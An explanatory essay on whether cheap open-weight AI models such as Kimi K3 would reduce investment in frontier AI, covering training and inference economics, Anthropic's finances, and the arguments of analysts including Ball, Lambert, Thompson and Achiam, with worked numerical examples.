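# Would cheap open-weight AI models slow investment in frontier AI?

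## How frontier AI models are paid for, and what open weights change

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, though its training data and code may stay private. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Developing a large model is expensive, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that anyone who downloads an open one avoids that expense.

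Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them are called frontier companies. In late 2026, the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People have worried for some years that free alternatives would give these companies less reason to build frontier models. In an overview written after the October 2023 US executive order on AI, CSET listed among the risks of open models that developers might lose revenue, which might make investment in costly research less attractive. The worry reached a much wider audience in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier.

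The dispute is about how much money goes into building more capable AI systems, and when those systems arrive. Diffusion, the spread of existing AI capability through the economy, is a separate question, because cheap models could easily speed it up while slowing frontier development.

### Training and inference

Training builds a model at a large one-off cost. Inference runs it for users, at a cost that grows with use. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, puts the difference in accounting terms. Research and development is a fixed cost: a company that spends $1 million on it has spent $1 million whether it goes on to sell $100 thousand or $100 million of its product. The inference bill rises with sales. If it costs 50 cents to generate the tokens behind each dollar of revenue, then $100 million of revenue brings a $50 million bill.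 (A token is a small piece of text or other data that a model processes, and companies usually charge by the million.)

AI companies can spread the cost of training over all their users, but they pay for inference each time somebody uses the model. Ordinary software has almost no such recurring cost, since one more copy of a program costs next to nothing.

The research organization Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on computing power for training and about $2.7 billion on inference, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Subtracting inference from revenue leaves $1.8 billion, which is a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40%. That $1.8 billion is less than half of what the company spent on computing power for training.

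A company can recover the cost of training a model from sales only through its gross margin, so it has to charge more for inference than inference costs, and do so long enough to cover the training run. If it sold inference at cost, it would recover none of the training cost, however many customers it had.

It is hard for a frontier model to stay competitive long enough to recover its development costs. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) examines GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. It estimates OpenAI's gross profit over those four months at about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. The comparison is rough, because the public figures cover all of OpenAI's products and some of the research will have gone into later models too. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had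 arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and a model that customers leave so soon has little time to earn back what was spent on it.

An AI company's accounts can show a loss even when each of its models is profitable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore prefers to treat each model as a separate business. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model and clears $2 billion from it the next year, while spending $5 billion on its successor. The accounts for that year show a $3 billion loss, although the first model has earned back twice its cost. Dubach notes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that this reasoning depends on each model earning a multiple of its cost, and that open competitors threaten this by shortening the period in which a company can charge premium prices.

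### Where the money comes from

A fast-growing company may need outside money even if its margins are healthy. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* gives the example of a company with a 50% gross margin. It can use half of its computing power to serve customers, and the income will also pay for the other half, which it can use for research. It could continue this way indefinitely. But the company might expect its computing power to triple by next year, and want to use as much for research now as it will use to serve customers then. That research would take one and a half times all the computing power it has today, so this year's sales cannot cover it. OpenAI's accounts show a gap of this kind. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion.

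Four sources can fill the gap: retained profit, shares sold to investors, debt, and the cash of large technology companies. Anthropic, which published its finances in October 2026 before listing on the stock market, draws on all four.

Retained profit is the smallest source of funding. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its spending commitments come to about $895.4 billion, so the second-quarter profit would have covered roughly a thousandth of them.

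Selling shares brings in far more. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated that the company had already raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion on hand. Shareholders buy a claim on future profits, so what they will pay depends more on the margins they expect years from now than on this quarter's.

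Lenders expect repayment with interest whether or not the next model succeeds. Broadcom, a chip company, provides $42 billion of notes that pay the rent on Anthropic's chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, as Rijo describes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Some loans, called convertible notes, turn into shares. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, trace $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss over nine months to such notes and similar contracts. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed the noteholders became worth more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

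Large technology companies fund frontier AI in several ways, including by buying stakes in developers. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, while Amazon bought about $5.0 billion and offered up to $15 billion more. Google can defer part of its additional investment if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic has beaten those targets so far, but lower prices could directly reduce its funding by causing it to miss them.

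They also pay through capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Anthropic does little of this itself. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies own the leased assets and rely on Anthropic's rent. Google can pay to train its Gemini models from its advertising and cloud earnings, without outside investors.

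This spending responds slowly to a fall in prices. Anthropic usually contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, which Strauss and O'Reilly compare to an airline leasing aircraft, because the payments begin when the planes arrive, whether or not they are full. By Zinner's figures, its agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon set minimum payments of about $269 billion in total, which it owes even if it uses less capacity. But many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). A price collapse would therefore strain the company's finances well before it left the data centers idle, and would affect investment mainly through later contracts. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, are an exception, because either side can cancel them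 on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

### What happens when anyone can host the model

Open weights are free to download, but running them still takes chips and electricity. Anyone who has the chips can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, which holds down the price of access.

Suppose a host can serve an open-weight model for $2 per million tokens and charges $5. A second host downloads the same weights and charges $4. Customers have little reason to stay with the first host, since both sell the same model, so it cuts its price to $3. The hosts keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the cost of inference. The model's developer faces the same competition. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that if DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, tried to take a large margin, another host would undercut it with DeepSeek's own model.

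This is an extreme case of commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable and buyers choose on price. Some suppliers can still profit. In an example from Stratechery, three suppliers can each make ten units of a commodity, at $10, $15 and $20 apiece, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The price settles at $20, the cost of the most expensive supplier that the market still needs. That supplier makes no profit, but the other two do. A host with cheap electricity and well-run chips can likewise make money from an open model, but unless the license requires payment, none of that money goes to whoever trained the model.

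Appropriability is economists' term for the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep before others copy it. A developer that gives away its weights accepts low appropriability, at least on sales of inference. Closed developers have a weaker version of the same problem because rivals can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This gives the rival part of the stronger model's capability without paying for all of the research behind it.

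Competition among hosts affects what a closed frontier model can charge only to the extent that customers regard the open model as a substitute. If the frontier model is better, its owner can charge the open model's price plus whatever the difference is worth to the buyer, which may be large for difficult work and zero for routine work. Prices per token can also mislead, because a model that needs many more tokens to reach the right answer may cost as much per answer as a model with a higher price per token. Stratechery cites reports that Kimi K3 has this weakness.

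### A worked example

The figures below are invented, partly because the real ones are secret. Anthropic's filing omits token volumes, revenue per token and cost per token, and Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to correct this.

If a company spends $1 billion on a training run, charges $10 per million tokens, and spends $4 to serve them, it has $6 per million tokens left to cover the training cost. Its break-even volume is the training cost divided by the difference between the price and the serving cost, or about 167 trillion tokens.

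Then somebody releases an open-weight model good enough that customers will no longer pay more than $5. The serving cost has not changed.

| | Before the free rival | After the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $4 | $4 |
| Left to pay for training | $6 | $1 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 20% |
| Tokens sold to break even | 167 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
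| Revenue at break-even | $1.67 billion | $5 billion |

The price has halved, but the company now has to sell six times as much to pay for training, because the whole cut comes out of the part of the price that covered that cost.

The lower price is a bigger problem if the model is soon replaced. If the company sells 50 trillion tokens a month, it used to break even in a little over three months, and now it needs 20. If a better model replaces this one after six months, the company will have collected only $300 million towards its $1 billion training run, compared with $1.8 billion at the old price.

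The sixfold increase depends on the numbers chosen. If serving had cost only $1, the break-even volume would have slightly more than doubled, from 111 trillion tokens to 250 trillion. If it had cost $5, the company could not have broken even at any volume. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* stresses that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly over time. If the company in the example cut its serving cost to $2, it would break even at 333 trillion tokens, even with the price at $5.

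The company would still keep selling its existing model, because the $1 billion is already spent and every million tokens sold at $5 brings in $1 more than it costs to serve. But an investor who expects the next models to sell at $5 too would have to predict six times the sales before a second $1 billion training run looked as safe as the first did.

### The slowdown argument and three replies

The slowdown argument, which generalizes from cases like this one, is that cheap open-weight models reduce how much frontier companies can charge above the cost of inference, which lowers the return on training a frontier model. Investors would then fund fewer and smaller training runs, and more capable systems would arrive later.

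One reply is that cheaper models enlarge the market, perhaps by more than the sixfold growth that the invented company needed. People who argue this often add that chips and cloud services are complements of AI models, meaning that they sell better when models get cheaper, so the companies that sell computing power would gain from free models and keep investing. Another reply is that today's margins hardly matter to investors, who are betting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary. The last is that rivalry between nations, especially the United States and China, would lead governments to pay for frontier models if investors stopped.

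## The case that cheap open models slow frontier spending

On July 17, 2026, a day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball wrote on X that it was a very good model. But he also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", because "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex [capital expenditure]" (reposted in full by onusoz, 2026). "Decelerationist" was a jab at self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and were celebrating the release. Ball suspected that they liked open models mainly because governments cannot control them.

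The post did not explain the mechanism. When people pressed him, Ball granted that open models spread capable AI at least about as fast as closed ones do, as Chizhik (2026) recounts in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*. His claim was about how fast the best models improve, which depends on somebody spending billions on the next training run. If a free model soon matches every expensive one, being ahead stops bringing in revenue, and the reason to spend the billions disappears.

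Ball also worried about who would pay instead. If open-weight models came to dominate, he thought one probable outcome was "full AI communism", in which the state supplies AI as a public good. He called this a "dystopian hellscape", and said every advocate of open models he had met eventually conceded that things would end there. While he worked in government, many accelerationists lobbied him for a federal data center costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at subsidized rates and then give them away. They told him this was the only way AI could progress.

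Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures on July 6, eleven days before the post, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the think tank where he had worked. The job gave him an obvious interest in the matter, and Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, compared him to a taco corporation warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. OpenAI sells closed models and faces growing price pressure from Moonshot and DeepSeek, as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* points out.

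But Ball held much the same view before OpenAI hired him. In March 2026, in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said that a world of commoditized models would be "really bleak", and he disliked the prospect of an international consortium paying for AI, calling it a "socialist outcome". He also described open weights as insurance against governments that want to control people's access to AI. The two positions are compatible if open models remain a fallback. On Ball's account, the problem arises if they dominate the market, because private investors then stop funding AI and only the state is left to pay for it.

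Most of the angry replies to the July post were about Ball's guess that the Trump administration would scare companies away from Chinese models by creating regulatory risk around them, which critics took for a proposal. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz says that Ball was making a prediction and did not favor a ban. Two of the critics Chizhik quotes did address the economics. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, said Ball's claim holds only if you measure progress by the speed of model development and ignore what people do with the models. Krish Ray, a developer, suggested that putting capable AI in many hands might be the best way to speed progress up. Ball conceded that this could be true in the short term but stood by his argument about long-term capital.

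### Lambert's two channels

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has spent years building and promoting open models, gave the clearest account of the mechanism. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he wrote "He is right" after quoting Ball's claim.

Lambert argues that strong open models greatly reduce the margins closed developers can hope for. The developers then have less profit to reinvest in future models. Investors also lower their estimates of what the companies will be worth in the long run, so later funding rounds raise less.

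Some invented numbers show how the second effect works. Suppose investors expect a company to eventually earn $50 billion a year, and value it at 20 times that, or $1 trillion. It can raise $80 billion by selling 8% of its shares. If free models lead investors to expect $25 billion a year instead, the company is worth $500 billion, and selling 8% raises only $40 billion. To raise $80 billion, it would have to sell 16%, which its existing shareholders may refuse.

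The second channel now matters far more than the first. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was under $1 billion, while its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion. The second channel can also operate before a company loses any revenue, since investors only have to expect lower margins. So healthy accounts today would not prove Lambert wrong, although they would suggest that the investors he describes are too nervous.

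Lambert thinks the two effects together will delay the most transformative models but not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomes the delay because it gives people more time to work out the hard problems that new capabilities bring, and because it leaves less power with a few companies, any one of which would probably have trouble controlling such a technology safely. Meanwhile, cheaper models help the rest of the economy adopt AI.

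Lambert wants some slowdown, so he has little reason to dispute the mechanism, but his agreement does show that it is not just an OpenAI talking point. But he also wants American companies to keep making the best models, and he said in the March conversation that AI would not be economically sustainable if everything were open.

### Partial agreement

Mowshowitz agrees that open models reduce the financial rewards of innovation. He thinks this effect would probably dominate if, for example, the law required frontier developers to publish their weights. He is less sure about today, when developers can keep their best models closed, because he also sees a "straightforward case" that open models speed up frontier development. Anyone can build on a published model, including companies trying to catch up, and he believes this has mattered historically.

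The basic worry predates Kimi K3. In an earlier online discussion of AI races, a commenter questioned the common assumption that competition always speeds up progress. Training the best models takes a great deal of capital, the commenter argued, and rival companies split the money available. Commercial and open alternatives also lower margins. With less prospect of a monopoly, investors make smaller bets and want their money back sooner. The commenter cited Bell Labs as a precedent. It was the research arm of the American telephone monopoly and produced many of the advances behind modern information technology. The commenter did not claim to know which side the evidence favors.

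This version of the argument is about competition in general, not open weights in particular. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another if there were no open models. Anyone who blames open models for low margins has to show that margins would be higher without them, even with this competition.

### The links in the argument

Put together, the slowdown argument makes six claims:

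1. Open models stay close behind the frontier.
2. Buyers switch to them, or could credibly threaten to.
3. Frontier companies' margins fall as a result.
4. Investors respond by putting in less money.
5. Nobody else makes up the difference.
6. Less money means slower progress.

The effect can shrink at every step. A large fall in margins might lead to a modest fall in investment and a delay of a few weeks.

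How closely an open model must follow the frontier to slow spending depends on how fast a frontier company earns its money back. Ball argued in June, in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, that companies have only a few months after a release before the model falls behind the frontier, competition emerges and margins shrink. An open model that arrived two years later would hardly matter. The invented company with the $1 billion training run was recovering $300 million a month until a free rival forced it to halve its price. If the rival arrives after six months, the company has already recovered the cost of the training run. If it arrives after three, the company is still $100 million short and recovers only $50 million a month from then on.

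Estimates of the real gap fall in this range. Lambert put Kimi K3 three to five months behind the best closed models. Mowshowitz estimated at least four months, and most likely six. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best open model has been about six months behind for several years and probably will be in the future. Yet in March both Ball and Lambert had expected the gap to widen, because the American companies' advantages in computing power, data and talent compound. If the gap does widen later, the slowdown argument becomes much weaker. Repeated measurements can settle this, provided that they include long and difficult tasks. Mowshowitz suspects that K3's benchmark scores overstate its abilities.

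There is some evidence that buyers switch to cheaper models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones even before K3 came out. According to a figure Chizhik cites, Chinese open-weight models processed about 61% of tokens in spring 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many competing models. But people who use such a marketplace find switching easiest, and a token count weights cheap and expensive models equally.

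In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, reported by The Decoder, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who switched from Sol to K3 would have saved about 10% and received a somewhat weaker model. Mowshowitz says that for a large share of his use, he would pay ten times as much for the best models as for those a step below. Better evidence would be data on how many customers leave the frontier companies, how much customers reduce their spending, and for what kinds of work.

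A company can lose its margin without losing any customers if it has to cut prices to keep them. But serving costs limit how far a competitor can undercut it. Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was about 40%, so a host with the same serving costs could have undercut its prices by at most that much without losing money. David Manheim, quoted by Mowshowitz, says computing costs largely determine the price of any model, open or closed.

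Prices and gross margins in company accounts can show whether this squeeze has happened, although margins can hold steady while prices drop because serving costs fall quickly. The pressure can also come from closed rivals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 after a little more than three months, sooner than an open model would have by most of these estimates. Open weights add to the pressure because hosts with no training costs to recover can keep selling at prices a closed developer could not sustain.

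Ten days after Ball's post, Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reported that venture capital firms' easy returns looked less certain. The firms had promised their own backers cash from the coming stock market listings of frontier companies, but the American technology industry had suddenly taken to open models. Anthropic's record share sale four months later suggests that investors' doubts were not very serious, although nobody can observe what it would have raised without K3. The most useful comparisons are of valuations, funding rounds and spending plans before and after each strong open release.

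Companies might also respond to lost profits by racing harder. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* presents a formal model that suggests the opposite, but one commenter objected that a somewhat cautious company might hold back while its current models are profitable, then push ahead once free competitors take those profits away.

Ball's claim that nobody else would make up the difference is hard to reconcile with his forecast that the state will end up supplying AI. If the state replaces the lost investment, total spending need not fall. For both of his complaints to hold, governments would have to spend less than investors would have, or spend the money less well. He and Lambert seem to believe something like this. When they discussed a publicly funded consortium in March, Lambert called it a bad outcome "for how good the AI is", and Ball agreed.

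Large technology companies could pay too. Microsoft, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz signed a public letter in support of open-weight models in July. According to Axios, they probably see such models as a source of demand. Google already gives away Android, its phone software. Mowshowitz accepts Android as a precedent but presumes the strategy would not make financial sense at current levels of AI spending. Lambert says no company has ever sold more of one thing by giving away another that cost a trillion dollars to make. Government budgets and the accounts of companies that release open models will show how much either kind of funder is willing to spend.

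Even if total spending fell, progress might not slow in proportion. Moonshot has roughly 300 employees and far less money than its American rivals, and it says K3's design and training methods turn computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as those of its previous generation. That could mean money matters less than the frontier companies think. Another explanation, from Lambert, is that catching up costs less than inventing the next step. If he is right, we can infer little from K3's low cost about how the leaders would manage on smaller budgets. The length of any delay depends on how much of AI progress comes from computing power and how much from ideas. Studies of past models can help separate the two.

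Some of those ideas may come from openness itself. Lambert traces one part of K3's design to a method that researchers, many of them at universities, introduced in late 2024 and that had reached frontier-scale models by mid-2026. Mowshowitz has this kind of borrowing in mind when he says open models can speed up the frontier. But this method spread through published research, and a company can publish research without releasing its weights.

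## The case that cheaper models enlarge the market and sustain investment

A company that earns less on each sale can still earn more in total if it sells enough. Many people who reject the slowdown argument on economic grounds start from this point. They accept that free models lower prices, but expect the lower prices to bring in enough new uses to sustain investment in AI.

Some of these uses could not exist at frontier prices. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $25 per million output tokens, with the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15. A small app that generates 100 million output tokens a month would pay $2,500 for Opus and $115 for M2.5. The newsletter A Letter a Day predicts that there will be a great many specialized apps that can afford only the lower price. It counts their usage as new volume, not as business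 taken from the closed companies.

But the app's $115 goes to whoever hosts M2.5. Anthropic benefits from a bigger market only if it wins some of the new demand at prices above its costs. Ben Thompson of Stratechery thinks this will happen.

### Thompson's commodity market

Thompson argues that for many tasks, a correct answer is becoming a commodity, even though tokens are not. If Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can both build the same simple app, the buyer has no reason to pay more for Sol's version. A company in such a market cannot make money by charging more than its rivals, so it needs lower costs.

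The three suppliers in his example can make 10 units each, and they fare very differently when buyers want 25 units at $20.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold | Profit per unit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

Companies A and B can slightly undercut company C, so they sell everything they make, and C sells the remaining five units. A earns $100 even though it has no power to set the price. C covers the cost of making its units but has nothing left for research or debt, so Thompson expects it to go bankrupt.

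But A's profit depends on buyers needing C. Suppose a fourth supplier arrives who can make 10 units at $12 each, and buyers want 28 units at $15. A, B and the newcomer can supply everybody, so C shuts down and the price drops to $15. A still sells 10 units but earns only $50. If demand later grew to 35 units at $20, buyers would need C again, and A would be back to $100. A low-cost supplier therefore does well as long as demand exceeds what it and the other low-cost suppliers can produce.

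Even then, $100 may not cover the research that made A the cheapest supplier. A makes a profit if that research cost $80, but if it cost $150, A would need to sell more or keep selling for longer.

### Who has the lowest costs?

Ben Thompson of Stratechery thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are probably the low-cost suppliers, and he strongly doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run. Anthropic and OpenAI serve many customers, and their models need relatively few tokens to reach a good answer. They also reach each level of capability months before anyone else, which gives them time to make it cheaper to serve, with help from their own best models, before open models catch up.

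Anthropic has also spent years working on software that assigns work to the most suitable chips across several suppliers' clouds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this software holds down the company's costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

Public prices allow a rough check of Thompson's claim. Output tokens cost $15 per million on K3 and $30 on Sol. But the average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost about a dollar on either model, which implies that Sol used far fewer tokens.

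It is harder to know how much of each price is profit. Wing's *Kimi* (2026), an analysis by a venture capital firm, estimates gross margins above 80% on closed-model companies' sales to developers and about 40% to 45% on serving open models. On those figures, the average task would cost about 20 cents to serve on Sol and more than 50 cents on K3, and Thompson would clearly be right. But the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, cites widely reported gross margins of 40% to 50% for inference. If Sol's margin is in that range, the two models cost about the same to serve. K3 does not look much cheaper to run on either estimate.

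### Scarce chips hold prices up

Thompson says his commodity analysis does not apply for now, because customers want more frontier AI than the companies have chips to provide. SpaceXAI can rent chips to Anthropic at a high margin, and Anthropic can afford them because its own markup is even higher. He thinks Chinese models seem cheap mainly because the chip shortage lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than they otherwise could.

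Free weights do not relieve the shortage of computing power, because open models need chips too. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* had pointed out in April that good open models make it worthwhile for other companies to buy computing power, so frontier companies have to pay more for theirs.

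Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, depending on the length of the requests. It uses several rough proxies to estimate demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. These ranges are too wide to show whether there was a shortage. But capacity was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year and demand by a factor of about 10, so another year of the same trends would nearly triple demand relative to capacity.

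A shortage of chips protects prices, but a company with no spare chips cannot make up for a price cut by selling more. The technology writer Martin Alderson argued in the summer of 2026 that, for this reason, Anthropic was the leading company least able to answer cheaper models with price cuts.

Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures. To serve the demand, it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing power. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes this as the more expensive capacity the company uses when demand exceeds its long-term contracts. The ratio of revenue to computing spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72, according to the research firm Sacra. Revenue minus computing spending, which includes research as well as inference, rose by only about 15%, from roughly $6 billion to $7 billion. K3 came out in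 the third quarter, but Anthropic attributed the lower ratio mainly to the expensive chips.

Evans expects the shortage to end. A trillion dollars or more of data center spending is coming, models are becoming cheaper to run, and the surge in demand in early 2026 came mostly from a single use, software development. Once supply catches up, frontier companies will face the kind of market Thompson describes.

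### Can volume pay for research?

Thompson thinks frontier companies can live with competition from cheap Chinese models. He suspects they worry about it because they are used to training costing more than inference, so that each sale had to contribute a lot to the next training run. Anthropic's 2025 accounts fit that description. But AI agents, which can work for long periods without a person, use far more tokens than chatbots, so he expects the inference market to grow much faster than training costs, even if those costs keep soaring.

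Suppose a company has $10 billion of revenue at a gross margin of 60%, which leaves $6 billion for research and everything else. If its revenue grows to $60 billion while its margin falls to 25%, it has $15 billion left and can afford a much larger training run.

Evans is less optimistic that the companies building frontier models will collect the money. He compares tokens to mobile data, which also costs more to supply as people use more of it. Mobile traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years, and mobile networks now take in about $1 trillion a year. Yet their share prices have stayed flat because other companies captured the value of what people do with their phones. He thinks frontier model companies will end up in the same position unless something changes, such as one of them pulling far ahead of the others.

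His comparison also gives the optimists some support. Mobile operators still spend $200 billion a year on capital expenditure, so poor returns did not stop them from building. But they were mostly adding capacity for a service that customers already used, whereas an investor in a training run is paying for a model that does not exist yet and that a rival may copy within months.

### Linux, and the appetite for capital expenditure

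Dean Ball predicted that the state would end up providing AI as a public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can easily exclude those who do not pay. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) replies that private companies can provide public goods too, and that open-source software is the standard example.

Stout expects that if AI models become commodities, companies will make their money from other things, such as applications and distribution, and will have good reason to keep investing. The same happened with Linux, a free operating system that does many of the same things as Windows and macOS. Linux became the foundation of Android and of much of the cloud computing business.

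Linux shows that a free product can support a great deal of investment around it, although it hurt the companies that sold Unix, an older family of operating systems. Linux is weaker evidence of who would pay for an expensive new model. It grew through many contributions, and a company could improve the part it needed without paying for the rest. But a large training run needs most of the money before anyone has a useful model.

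Stout also thinks Ball contradicts himself by saying both that the frontier is very valuable and that free open models will destroy the investment needed to reach it. In Stout's view, open models are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier capabilities, and customers who switch have decided that those capabilities are not worth the price.

A frontier model could be worth a lot to customers and still not earn back its developer's costs, because customers who value it highly may decide to wait six months for a free copy. Silicon Continent similarly distinguishes what buyers would be willing to pay for AI from the price sellers can charge when they face competition.

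The robotics researcher Eric Jang questioned another part of Ball's argument, that lower margins reduce the appetite for capital expenditure. Jang has a good case against Ball's specific claim that open models deter "AI capex". The companies that buy most of the chips earn their return by renting them out or using them in their own products, whether the model running on them is open or closed. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) called the excitement over K3 good news for Nvidia's shareholders, even as the company's shares fell, because the most capable version of K3 needs Nvidia chips costing several million dollars.

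Wing estimates that by 2030 the difference between margins on closed and open models could move about $90 billion a year from model makers to the businesses that supply computing power and run models. The estimate applies a gap of 35 percentage points to an inference market of about $250 billion. This forecast is speculative. If it is even roughly right, there will be plenty of money for data centers, but the businesses that have it may not want to spend it on frontier training.

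### Achiam's two effects

Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, gave the best answer to the argument that cheaper models sustain investment by enlarging the market. He agrees that cheap tokens raise demand for computing power for inference, but argues that the return on computing power for training can fall at the same time.

Suppose that when a free rival forces the invented company from earlier to halve its price, its sales quadruple.

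| Each month | At $10 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 50 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Revenue | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of inference | $200 million | $800 million |
| Left to pay for training | $300 million | $200 million |

Revenue has doubled, and the company uses four times as much computing power to serve its customers, which would benefit Nvidia and the cloud companies. But the company has a third less to spend on training. Jang would be right about capital expenditure, but the company would still have less reason to build the next model, as Ball argues.

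Achiam's objection applies even if sales grow far more than this. Thompson's argument shows that a large company might be able to afford training, but an investor also wants to know how much extra profit the next model would bring in. If a free copy will soon push that model's price down too, a rich company may decide to spend its money on something else.

Selling at huge volumes increases the reward for research that lowers serving costs. If the invented company cuts its serving cost by $1 per million tokens, it saves $50 million a month at the old volume and $200 million at the new one. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that copying by open models speeds up the whole market, and his examples include two advances of this kind: OpenAI halved its inference costs, and Moonshot introduced a new design for part of its model. Cheaper inference can help a company offer stronger models by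 making larger ones affordable to run. But a company competing mainly on cost could just as well use the savings to sell today's capabilities for less.

### Can inference chips train frontier models?

Even if inference pays for most of the new data centers, their chips might later train frontier models. Companies already move chips between the two uses. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company assigns new chips first to its own products, then to research, and the rest to cloud customers. In remarks quoted by Stratechery, she said Microsoft's cloud business would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the latest chips.

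Chips have also moved from training to inference. The economist Brad DeLong notes that xAI, Meta and Google had reserved chips for training their own models but have rented them to Anthropic for inference. SpaceX's share filing, which Willison quotes, shows that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centers.

Inference and training need somewhat different equipment. A model processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, and the speed of the chips' arithmetic usually limits how fast it can do this. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step the chips have to read the weights from memory again. For Kimi K2.6 that means about 500 gigabytes per step, so memory speed becomes the limit. Training is more like reading the prompt, because it processes many tokens at once. The largest training runs also need thousands of chips to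 exchange results constantly. A company that bought chips mainly for their fast memory, or spread them over many small sites, would have trouble using them for such a run.

Contracts can also keep a developer from moving computing capacity to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that a developer may be unable to redirect capacity of this kind. This capacity made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025.

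These obstacles matter less than they might seem to, because chips that are poorly suited to the largest training runs could still do a lot of frontier research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that companies use only a small fraction of their research computing for the final runs that produce their models. Much of the rest goes to smaller experiments and to having models generate answers to learn from, which is inference.

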